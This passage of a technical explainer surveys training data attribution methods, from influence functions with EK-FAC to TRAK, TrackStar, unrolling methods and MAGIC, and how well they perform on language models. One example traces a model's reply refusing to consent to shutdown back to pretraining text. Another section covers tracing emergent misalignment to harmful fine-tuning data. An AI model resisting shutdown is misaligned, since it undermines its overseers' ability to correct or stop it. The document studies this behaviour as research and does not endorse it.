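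r ← v + (I − H)r

until r settles at H⁻¹v. If H were the single number 0.5 and v were 1, r would go from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5. Once this is done for a query, scoring each training example takes only a gradient and a dot product. But the repeated step can take thousands of rounds on a network, and every query needs its own.

The alternative that takes the least compute is to leave out the curvature and compare gradients directly, by dot product or by cosine similarity, which ignores their lengths. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a study of which training examples make a model give harmful answers, uses the cosine similarity of gradients at the end of training. A related method, TracIn, adds up gradient dot products over several points in training. But when Grosse and colleagues used plain dot products on a language model with 810 million parameters,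 the top-ranked passages had no noticeable relationship to the query.

By 2022, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. These were too small for Anthropic's researchers, because most of the behaviours they wanted to study appear only in larger models (*Tracing model outputs to the training data*, 2023). Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters by using EK-FAC, an approximation that extends K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

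K-FAC relies on the structure of a layer's gradient. When a layer multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix, the gradient for the weight in row j and column k is sⱼaₖ, where s is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The curvature for a pair of weights is the average of a product of four numbers, sⱼaₖsₗaₘ. K-FAC treats the inputs as independent of the output gradients, so this becomes the average of aₖaₘ times the average of sⱼsₗ. It also ignores curvature between different layers. The whole curvature matrix for a layer is then approximately

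G ≈ A ⊗ S

where A holds the averages for the inputs, S holds the averages for the output gradients, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while A and S together have 33.6 million. The inverse is just as compact, because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹.

The independence assumption is doubtful for a language model, where the gradient for a passage is a sum over many related tokens. EK-FAC keeps the directions of curvature that A and S imply but measures the amount of curvature along each one directly. It works as follows:

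1. Run text through the model, sample next tokens from the model's own predictions, and use the resulting activations and gradients to estimate A and S.
2. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, which give the directions of curvature for the layer.
3. Measure the average squared gradient along each direction, using the full gradient summed over tokens.
4. For each query, express its gradient in these directions, divide each part by the measured curvature plus λ, and convert back.
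5. Take the dot product with the gradient of every candidate training passage.

The first three steps are needed only once per model. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. They found that EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response about as well as the older repeated procedure did, and took far less time when there were several queries.

The fifth step was then the bottleneck, because computing a gradient for every pretraining passage takes about as much compute as pretraining did, and the gradients are too large to store. One solution was to score only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but that would miss influential passages with different wording. The other was to process many queries at once. Grosse and colleagues compressed each query's gradient so that hundreds fit in memory, then computed each training gradient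 once, compared it with all the query gradients, and discarded it. This let them search at least 10 million unfiltered passages, still only a fraction of the pretraining data.

One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared phrases with the query, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues computed the scores for pretrained models, so the scores concern how pretraining made such a reply possible, not how fine-tuning later changed its likelihood.

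They also left out the attention layers and counted only the MLP layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this shortcut on a tiny language model, and accuracy fell from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper describes the drop as acceptable for large models, though it is not negligible.

### Storing compressed gradients

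TRAK uses random projection to make training gradients small enough to store, so a new query needs only one new gradient and a search through the stored ones. It treats the network as linear in its parameters, which turns the problem into logistic regression with gradients as the inputs. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it from millions of numbers to k and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The curvature matrix is then only k by k, small enough to invert directly.

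TRAK also multiplies each score by one minus the probability the model gives to the training example's correct label, so an example the model already fits perfectly gets a score close to zero. Park and colleagues average the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data. This smooths out differences between training runs and helps with duplicates, because some of the models will have been trained on only one copy.

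*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* shows, under simplifying assumptions, that projecting from d dimensions to k can shrink an example's influence on itself to about k/d of its original value, while the paper's bound on the noise from projection shrinks only in proportion to √(k/d). Keeping one percent of the dimensions could therefore cut that influence to a hundredth and the noise bound only to a tenth.

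For large models, the projection matrix also takes up too much memory. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, calculated that an ordinary projection matrix for a model with eight billion parameters and k of about 4,000 would take up 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, uses the same structure as K-FAC. Since a layer's gradient is a product of a and s, LoGra projects the two vectors separately and multiplies the results, without forming the full gradient. Its projection matrices take up about one gigabyte.

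Choe and colleagues argue that discarding most of the gradient is justified because damping already does something similar. In their analysis, a damped score gives each direction a weight of c/(c + λ), where c is the direction's curvature and λ is the damping strength, so directions with very little curvature hardly affect the score. In their tests, keeping the high-curvature directions worked better than keeping random ones on two image tasks, but worse on the language model GPT-2.

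LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC in its developers' small-scale tests, but much faster. They estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours on one A100 processor to score a billion tokens of text against 256 queries. At the speeds they measured, LoGra would take about 59 hours to build its store and under two more hours to process the queries.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended the approach to an entire pretraining set. Their method, TrackStar, processes each gradient in four steps:

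1. Divide each parameter's gradient by its typical size, which the optimizer already tracks during training. This stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating.
2. Project the result down to 65,536 numbers.
3. Correct for curvature, using a mixture of gradients from the training data and from the queries.
4. Scale the vector to length one.

The influence score is the dot product of two such vectors. The third step uses the queries because they often share a template, such as "X is located in the following country". Without the correction, the search tended to return passages that resembled the template, whatever X was.

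The fourth step, normalization, made the largest difference. Without it, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages because long passages have large gradients. Chang and colleagues checked the rankings by taking one more training step on each of the ten top-ranked passages and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 0.04 percentage points with neither normalization nor the curvature correction, 1.95 with normalization alone, and 2.11 with both.

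A normalized score is not an estimate of what removal would do. A passage with a large gradient may have changed the model more, and scaling every vector to length one discards that difference in size. TrackStar's scores are useful for ranking candidates, but predicting the size of an effect, for example to divide a payment, requires unnormalized scores.

| Method | Stored | Work for a new query | Scale reached |
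|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing, or compressed training gradients | One gradient, then a comparison with every training gradient | 110 billion parameters, 512 passages |
| EK-FAC | Curvature factors (89 GB for Llama 3 8B) | Apply the inverse curvature, then recompute every training gradient | 52 billion parameters, over 10 million passages; 110 billion parameters, 512 passages |
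| TRAK | Compressed gradients from each of several models | Compress one gradient per model, then search | 300 million parameters in the original paper; 8 billion in a later version by Chang and colleagues |
| LoGra | Compressed gradients (3.5 TB) | Compress one gradient, then search | 8 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens |
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients (87 TB) | Compress one gradient, then search | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens |

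The figures for 110 billion parameters come from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who used the software library *dattri-LLM* to run these methods on four H200 processors. Each run covered only about 260,000 tokens of training text, far fewer than a pretraining set contains, so the runs show only that the calculation fits on the hardware. *LoRIF* (2026) describes storing or recomputing the training gradients as a separate bottleneck when there are many queries. Researchers often combine parts of several methods. For example, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how language models learn grammar, uses damped EK-FAC and then normalizes by the size of the training gradient.

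### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inverse Hessian. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the trained model and measures the loss of each copy on a training example and on the query. The example's score is the covariance of the two losses across the copies, so it is positive when copies that do badly on the example also tend to do badly on the query.

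The example with four numbers shows why this works. If we sample values of θ with probability proportional to e raised to minus the total training loss, the samples form a bell curve around 4 with a variance of 1/8, which is 1/(nH). Steep curvature keeps the samples close together and flat curvature lets them spread out, so their spread contains the same information as the inverse Hessian. The covariance between the loss on the 10 and the loss on the query 5 is 3.03, while the influence formula gave 3. They differ because the covariance also reflects the curvature of these two individual losses, which the formula ignores.

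For a neural network, the samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary training steps. A pull towards the trained parameters keeps the samples from drifting along flat directions, much as damping does. Researchers usually run several independent chains of samples and pool them to estimate the covariance.

For each training example, the method needs the loss under every sampled model but no separate gradient. With 400 sampled models, it stores 400 numbers per document, while TrackStar stores 65,536. But each new query also needs a loss under the same 400 models, so a researcher must keep 400 copies of the parameters, run the sampling again, or collect all the queries beforehand.

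## Following an example's effect through the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model, so they don't account for when the model saw an example or how much training came afterwards. Unrolling methods go back through the training run to work out how an example changed the parameters at the step where the model saw it, and how much of that change remained by the end of training.

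### One step and the steps after it

Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 again, but fit θ by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small batch of examples. Here each batch is a single number. The gradient for a number z is 2(θ − z), so with a learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of the steps, each step replaces θ with

θ − 0.1 × 2(θ − z) = 0.8θ + 0.2z

Suppose θ starts at 0 and the numbers come in the order 10, 1, 2, 3. Then θ goes to 2, 1.8, 1.84 and finally 2.07. If we skip the step on the 10, θ stays at 0 and then goes to 0.2, 0.56 and 1.05. Skipping the step creates a gap of 2 between the runs, and each of the three later steps multiplies it by 0.8, leaving 2 × 0.8³ = 1.02. If the 10 came last, skipping it would change the final θ by 1.79, because no later step would narrow the gap.

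The factor 0.8 is 1 − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature, which is 2 here. With many parameters, the factor for step t becomes a matrix, I − ηₜHₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, used these matrices to estimate what they call SGD-influence. If a batch of b examples at step s includes z, and the run ends with step k, then leaving z out of that step changes the final parameters by about

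(ηₛ/b) (I − ηₖHₖ) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₂Hₛ₊₂)(I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₛ)

The score is the dot product of this change with the query's gradient. If z appears in several training steps, the changes from those steps add up. Later training soon erases z's effect in steep directions, where the factors are well below 1, but the effect lasts in flat directions, where they are close to 1.

The calculation avoids building these matrices by starting from the query's gradient at the end of the run and working backwards. This way, a single pass scores every training example for that query, but it needs the parameters from every step. For a model with seven billion parameters, that is about 14 gigabytes per step, or 1.4 petabytes for a run of 100,000 steps.

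Hara and colleagues tested SGD-influence on very small networks trained on 200 examples. They compared its ranking of the examples with the ranking from retraining without each one in turn, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. On three datasets, SGD-influence scored between 0.45 and 0.75, and Koh and Liang's formula scored between 0.27 and 0.54.

### TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley

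TracIn leaves out the later steps. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) start by crediting each example with the fall in the query's loss that results whenever the model takes a step on that example. These credits add up to the total fall over the run.

When the query is 5 and the training order is 10, 1, 2, 3, the query's loss falls from 25 to 8.57. The 10 gets a credit of 16 because its step reduced the loss from 25 to 9. But skipping the 10 would have raised the final loss by only 7.05, because the other three numbers would then have moved θ part of the way up from 0. SGD-influence gives 6.00, which is closer to 7.05 because it includes the later steps.

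Pruthi and colleagues see TracIn's approach as an advantage when the data contain near copies, because it gives credit to each copy, while removal scores would be close to zero. TracIn adds up an example's estimated effects during training, whereas a removal score estimates the effect of leaving the example out, so a high TracIn score does not mean that the model would do worse without the example.

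In practice, TracIn approximates each credit by the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, and computes it only at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Checkpoints from the middle of a run can be more useful than the last one, because gradients become small once the loss levels off. Pruthi and colleagues gave a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. This makes TracIn useful for cleaning data, but the experiment did not test predictions about retraining.

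In-Run Data Shapley (*Data Shapley in One Training Run*, 2024) also records effects step by step during training, but uses the Shapley value to divide each step's effect among the examples in the batch. To a first approximation, a step's effect is a sum of separate terms, one for each example, so each example's share is its own term, the same gradient dot product that TracIn uses. The method needs no retraining and gives one definite answer for the run it follows. The drawback, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, is that the developer must choose the queries before training starts. The method therefore can't be used to investigate a chatbot's answer that someone complains about later.

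### SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that summarizes the later training steps instead of following each one. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps at learning rate η then multiplies any earlier change to the parameters by about e^(−ηKσ).

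This makes it possible to score a pretraining document after the model has been fine-tuned. Suppose fine-tuning lasts 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so that ηK is 1. If the document changed the parameters in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 5, less than 1 percent of that change remains at the end, compared with 99 percent if the curvature is 0.01. The influence formula for the finished model cannot separate the two stages, because it assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets at once.

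SOURCE also gives a reason for damping. Over one segment, the effect of an example's repeated appearances is proportional to

(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

This factor is close to 1/σ in steep directions, as in the influence formula, and close to ηK in flat directions, because the run is too short for the parameters to move any further. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, the factor for a direction with curvature 0.001 is 9.95, about the same as the damped formula gives with λ = 0.1. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) therefore corresponds roughly to limiting the length of the run, and ordinary damped influence functions are approximately SOURCE with one segment.

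Bae and colleagues ran SOURCE with six checkpoints, which takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same curvature approximation. They report that it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods on models with up to 120 million parameters, with a clear advantage for networks that had not converged or had been trained in several stages.

### MAGIC and the single run

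*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example a weight and computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to those weights, differentiating through every step of the full training run. To avoid storing the model's state at every step, it saves a few states and recomputes the others as it works backwards.

Researchers tested MAGIC by removing a random 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, retraining the classifier, and repeating this with different images. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses accurately, as well as their order. The Gemma result covers only the instruction data used to train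 a LoRA adapter. The base model was part of the fixed starting point, so these scores cannot be used to trace anything to its pretraining.

In these tests, every retrained model started from the same initial parameters and saw the remaining examples in the same order. This removes the noise between training runs, which no method could predict from the data, but it also narrows the question to how this particular run would have gone without the removed examples.

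That question makes sense for a deployed chatbot if the developer kept a record of the run. The answer does not show whether a new run on the same data would have needed those examples. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest answering this broader question by averaging the predictions over several runs with different random choices. The fixed setup also puts TRAK at a disadvantage, because it is designed to average over models from different runs.

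Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. One CIFAR-10 query takes 15 minutes on an A100 processor, much less than TRAK or EK-FAC needs. But a thousand queries would take more than ten days, while the computing time for the other two methods hardly rises with the number of queries. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight does not make the derivative change sharply. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

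MAGIC's prediction is still a straight-line extrapolation, so it tends to get worse as more data is removed. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured a correlation of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 after removing 1 percent of the images and 0.78 after removing 5 percent. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, the correlation was above 0.99 at both removal levels. They also tried to reduce the computation by running one backward pass on a weighted mixture of queries. With 100 passes for 500 queries, their best method for predicting retraining scored 0.45 on the images and 0.55 on the stories, about half of what separate passes achieved.

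### Models trained with AdamW

The SGD-influence formula describes a model trained with SGD, but developers train most language models with AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It sets the size of the step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second.

On the first step of a run, this ratio is 1 or −1 however large the gradient is. If one example supplied half of the batch's gradient for some parameter, the SGD formula would predict that removing the example halves the step, but under AdamW the step would stay the same. On later steps, the running averages still include the example's earlier gradient, which the SGD formula ignores.

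Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They divide the errors of unrolling methods into three kinds:

- Config-level error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. The main case is using an SGD formula for a model trained with AdamW.
- Algorithm-level error comes from approximations in the formula, above all from treating the effect of removing an example as linear.
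- System-level error comes from rounding and from hardware that does not repeat a calculation exactly. It affects real retraining too, and was relatively small in their experiments.

The corrected method, AdamW-influence, tracks changes in the two running averages as well as in the parameters. This takes three times as much computation and working memory as the SGD version. Both versions are impractical to run on every parameter of a language model, so AdamW-influence uses random subsets and averages the results.

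To check the scores, they left an example out of one update, reran the rest of training with everything else unchanged, and measured the change in the query's loss. "Removal" here means removal from a single update, which is a narrower test than removing the example from the dataset. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
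|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| Small image network | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |

The correction helped in every case because it matched the optimizer. The AdamW formula is not better in general. When Deng and colleagues trained a small network with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence scored 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047. In-Run Data Shapley has a similar limitation. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the original version applies only to SGD.

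At the higher learning rate, even the corrected method reached only 0.276 on Llama, in a run of just 64 steps. This is because the formula uses the curvature from the original run, but a run without the example passes through slightly different parameters, where the curvature is also different. A higher learning rate makes each step larger, which increases the error at that step, and the errors compound over the rest of the run. If the factor for each step were 1 percent too high, the product would be 10 percent too high after 10 steps and 170 percent too high after 100.

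In the GPT-2 experiments at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, doubling the number of training examples lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96, and the correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327. On the small networks, AdamW-influence ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested when the batch came just before the end of training. These methods are therefore most reliable for recent data, and the figures above are unlikely to hold for a pretraining run with hundreds of thousands of steps.

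Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. Its estimates had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error, so they could help users decide which scores to distrust.

They attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation. But MAGIC is also linear and predicts the effects of small removals almost perfectly, although in a different test and with smooth training. Some of the error in the table probably comes from the other shortcuts in AdamW-influence, such as approximating the curvature and using only some of the parameters.

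### Influence that changes during training

Even a perfect estimate of an example's total effect can hide how that effect changed during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to list the features of eight living things, including a dog, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, and later mammals from birds.

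Lee and colleagues computed Bayesian influence functions at many points in a training run to track how training on a dog example affected a network's loss on a sparrow example. In the first stage, training on the dog helped with the sparrow because the network was learning features that all animals share. In the second stage it hurt, because training on the dog pushed the network towards mammal features that a sparrow lacks. When they retrained the network without the dog, the sparrow's loss showed a similar pattern over time.

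Influence also peaked when the network was learning a new distinction. Suppose that, among the altered copies of the model behind a Bayesian influence score, a share p have made the new distinction and the rest have not. This adds a term to the covariance of the two losses:

p(1 − p) × (difference in the first loss) × (difference in the second loss)

The differences are between copies that have the distinction and copies that don't. The term is largest when p is one half, and it is zero before and after the transition. To check that timing mattered, Lee and colleagues removed examples only during short periods of training. The removals did the most damage when influence peaked.

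They found similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Very early in training, learning from opening delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa, but it soon made those predictions worse. The influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text started to grow after about 128 steps, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. In a separate experiment, giving such patterns more weight sped up the development of the model's mechanism for copying them much more when done just as the mechanism began to form than when done earlier.

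A score computed only at the end of training can be close to zero for an example that mattered a lot earlier, or can even have the opposite sign. Adding up scores over the whole run may not solve this, because help at one stage and harm at another can cancel out. The sum may still correctly predict what would happen if a developer removed the example. But to find which data taught the model to distinguish animals from plants, a developer needs scores from when the model was learning to do so, which requires checkpoints saved during that period.

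## Tests of data attribution on language models

Researchers seldom have the compute to retrain a language model hundreds of times to test a method's scores. More often they check whether the highest-scoring training examples are the ones that caused the behaviour in question. This requires knowing the right answer in advance, so they usually plant or remove the relevant text themselves.

### Removing a grammatical pattern and looking for it

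For *Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, researchers at the IT University of Copenhagen split off all the training text with a particular property and tested whether influence scores could find it again. They did this in three steps:

1. Divide the training sentences into those that have the property and those that don't.
2. Train one model on everything and another only on the sentences without the property. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
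3. Score the training sentences for those questions, and count how many of the ten top-ranked ones come from the split-off text.

The second step confirms that the model needed the split-off text to answer those questions correctly. Earlier tests on pretraining data omitted this step and relied on the assumption that the model learned a behaviour from text that resembled that behaviour.

The models used GPT-2's design and had 125 or 356 million parameters. They were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. The properties were four points of grammar. Each test question was a pair of sentences, and the model was right if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence minus their influence on the ungrammatical one, so that equal effects on both would cancel out.

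The table shows the results, in percent, for 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The last three columns give the share of the top ten sentences that came from the split-off text.

| Test pair | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy without it | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
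| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns, but for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", seven of its top ten sentences came from outside the reflexive set. The researchers also tried BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 found reflexive sentences every time, which was almost guaranteed because the researchers had picked out those sentences by searching for the pronouns. It matched K-FAC on the "which girls" questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

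Some of the figures are uncertain. The first row is based on only 69 pairs and the second on 33, because few pairs passed the check in the second step. The filters also missed sentences they should have caught. In a sample checked by hand, the filter for the "which girls" pattern caught only 62 percent of them. A method that returned only genuine examples could therefore score as low as about 62, so K-FAC's 50.4 looks fairly good. The filter for "there are few" missed 22 percent, which may be why the model trained without that text still did so well.

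Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine forms. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, the study of grammar learning, found that for 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. A low recovery rate can therefore mean that the model learned from less obvious text rather than that the scores were wrong.

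For "himself" and "anymore", subtracting the influence on the ungrammatical sentence greatly increased the number of top-ranked sentences that came from the split-off text. Someone investigating a chatbot's answer usually has only that answer, so they would have to come up with a suitable wrong answer and subtract the influence on it.

### Tracing facts

Facts were harder than grammar, and the difficulty began with removing the relevant sentences from the training data. The researchers trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They started with 7,731 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and kept the 3,221 whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, as well as sentences that mentioned only one of them if that name was not too common.

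The full Wikipedia model got 659 of these facts right, and the model trained without the matching sentences still got 398 of them right. The filter probably missed some sentences that used other names, and earlier work suggests that models can also get facts right by giving common answers or generalizing from related facts. The filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. For example, with most mentions of Warsaw removed, "Warsaw" no longer competes with "Prague" as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

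For the 261 facts that the filtered model lost, no method did well. At best, 26 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both names on one training text and 35 percent on the other. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and about a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame the fragments on normalization, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. Normalization keeps long, irrelevant passages out of TrackStar's results, but here it seems to have let in short, irrelevant ones.

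Earlier studies of fact tracing, which *Under the Influence* reviews, also had disappointing results:

- Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on facts it did not already know. BM25 was better than TracIn at finding the training examples that stated them.
- Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar retrieved passages stating a fact less well than BM25 did.
- Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A document supporting the fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

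BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts in the Copenhagen experiment, partly because of the subtraction. If the pair is "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared word "Paris" cancels out, and BM25 searches for any sentence about France. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers used only the true sentence.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Influence functions are meant to identify the documents that make a model more likely to produce a fact, which may not be the documents that state it. These results are therefore less damaging than they would be for a method meant to find sources.

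Suppose a model correctly says that a bridge opened in 1932. One training document states this, but so do forty others, and the model has learned the year so well that this document's gradient is close to zero, so removing it would change almost nothing. A second document lists things that happened in the same town in 1932. It never mentions the bridge, but it may have raised the probability of "1932" after the town's name. A third document gives the opening dates of other bridges, and it may have taught the model to follow "opened in" with a year. An influence function could correctly rank the second and third documents above the first.

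BM25 has the opposite bias. It does not use the model, so it would return the forty-one documents that state the year even if the model had learned nothing from them or had never trained on them.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and the model's training data. A match can help check whether a claim has a source or whether the model may have copied a passage, but it does not show that the answer would have been different without the matching document. The absence of a match is only weak evidence that a fact did not come from the training data, because the model could have learned it from text with different wording.

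Exact matching is probably least useful for tracing habits a model learned in fine-tuning, such as working through a problem in steps or refusing certain requests. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked at which fine-tuning examples different methods treat as similar. BM25 often grouped examples because they contained the same stock instructions. Methods based on gradients or on the model's internal states tended to group examples that called for similar kinds of response, even when they shared few words. For instance, they might group a refusal to answer a harmful question with a statement of the model's knowledge cutoff date.

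### How far methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods, which fall into four families based on the information they use: gradients, the model's internal states, similarity measured by a separate text-embedding model, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents in each case.

Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. Another test measured how often one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher for the same query, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only within a family, and the only pairings across families to exceed 65 percent were between shared-word methods and text embeddings. The results were similar for every model and dataset.

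This prediction test is more lenient than it sounds, because it fits a separate rule for each query and the rule can use the scores in reverse. Two methods that ranked all the documents in exactly opposite orders would get a perfect score on it. This may help explain why influence functions and plain gradient similarity predicted each other's choices well even though their rankings had almost no correlation on average.

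Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models without the top-ranked documents, so their results can't show which family of methods is right, but they do show that the choice of method matters a great deal. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone who wanted to blame a particular document could try several methods until one ranked it highly.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared methods by how useful they are in practice. Their benchmark has three tasks:

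- **Choosing training data.** The method selects examples, and a model trained on them takes a set of standard tests.
- **Finding harmful data.** The method has to pick out fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones.
- **Tracing facts.** The method has to find the evidence for a stated fact. Some of the evidence is paraphrased, so that matching words is not enough.

No method did best on all three. On some tasks, simple alternatives that do not attempt attribution, such as asking a language model to classify the examples, did as well or better. The results also depended on details of the test. When the harmless data included polite refusals of harmful requests, attribution methods became much worse at finding the unsafe examples, which cover the same subjects as the refusals. A developer who used attribution scores to filter training data might therefore remove some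 of the examples that make the model safe.

### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

An influence function starts from one output, and its wording can dominate the results. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying and using a weapon. The answer also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions mostly identified training data about general topics, such as legal terms and tax relief, that were unrelated to the malice.

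Concept Influence replaces the output with a direction inside the model. When a model reads a text x, each layer produces a long list of numbers, a(x), called its activations. Researchers can often find a direction v in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. The dot product v · a(x) then measures how strongly the trait is present. The influence formula uses the query only through the gradient of its loss, so Kowal and colleagues put the gradient of the trait measure in its place. Apart from sign and scale, the score of a training example z becomes

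∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence score. On 1,000 training examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and influence functions took 1,161. The large gain in speed comes from two rough approximations that leave out the curvature and the parameter gradients:

- Projection difference computes v · [a(training response) − a(the model's own response)], which measures how much more of the trait the training response has than what the model would have written anyway. It took 142 seconds.
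- Vector filter computes v · a(training response), without the comparison. It took 57 seconds, about a twentieth of the time.

Kowal and colleagues tested all of these on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. They used four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the rest contained bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or mistakes in mathematics. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, retrained the model, and had another model rate its answers for malice.

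Concept Influence gave the best results on every dataset. Training only on the top-ranked 10 to 20 percent of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the full mixture. The fast approximations did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with objectionable opinions. They did badly on the mathematics data, where vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong step in a calculation does not look malicious, and vector filter only measures how the model represents the text before fine-tuning, while the full method estimates how training on the text would change the parameters.

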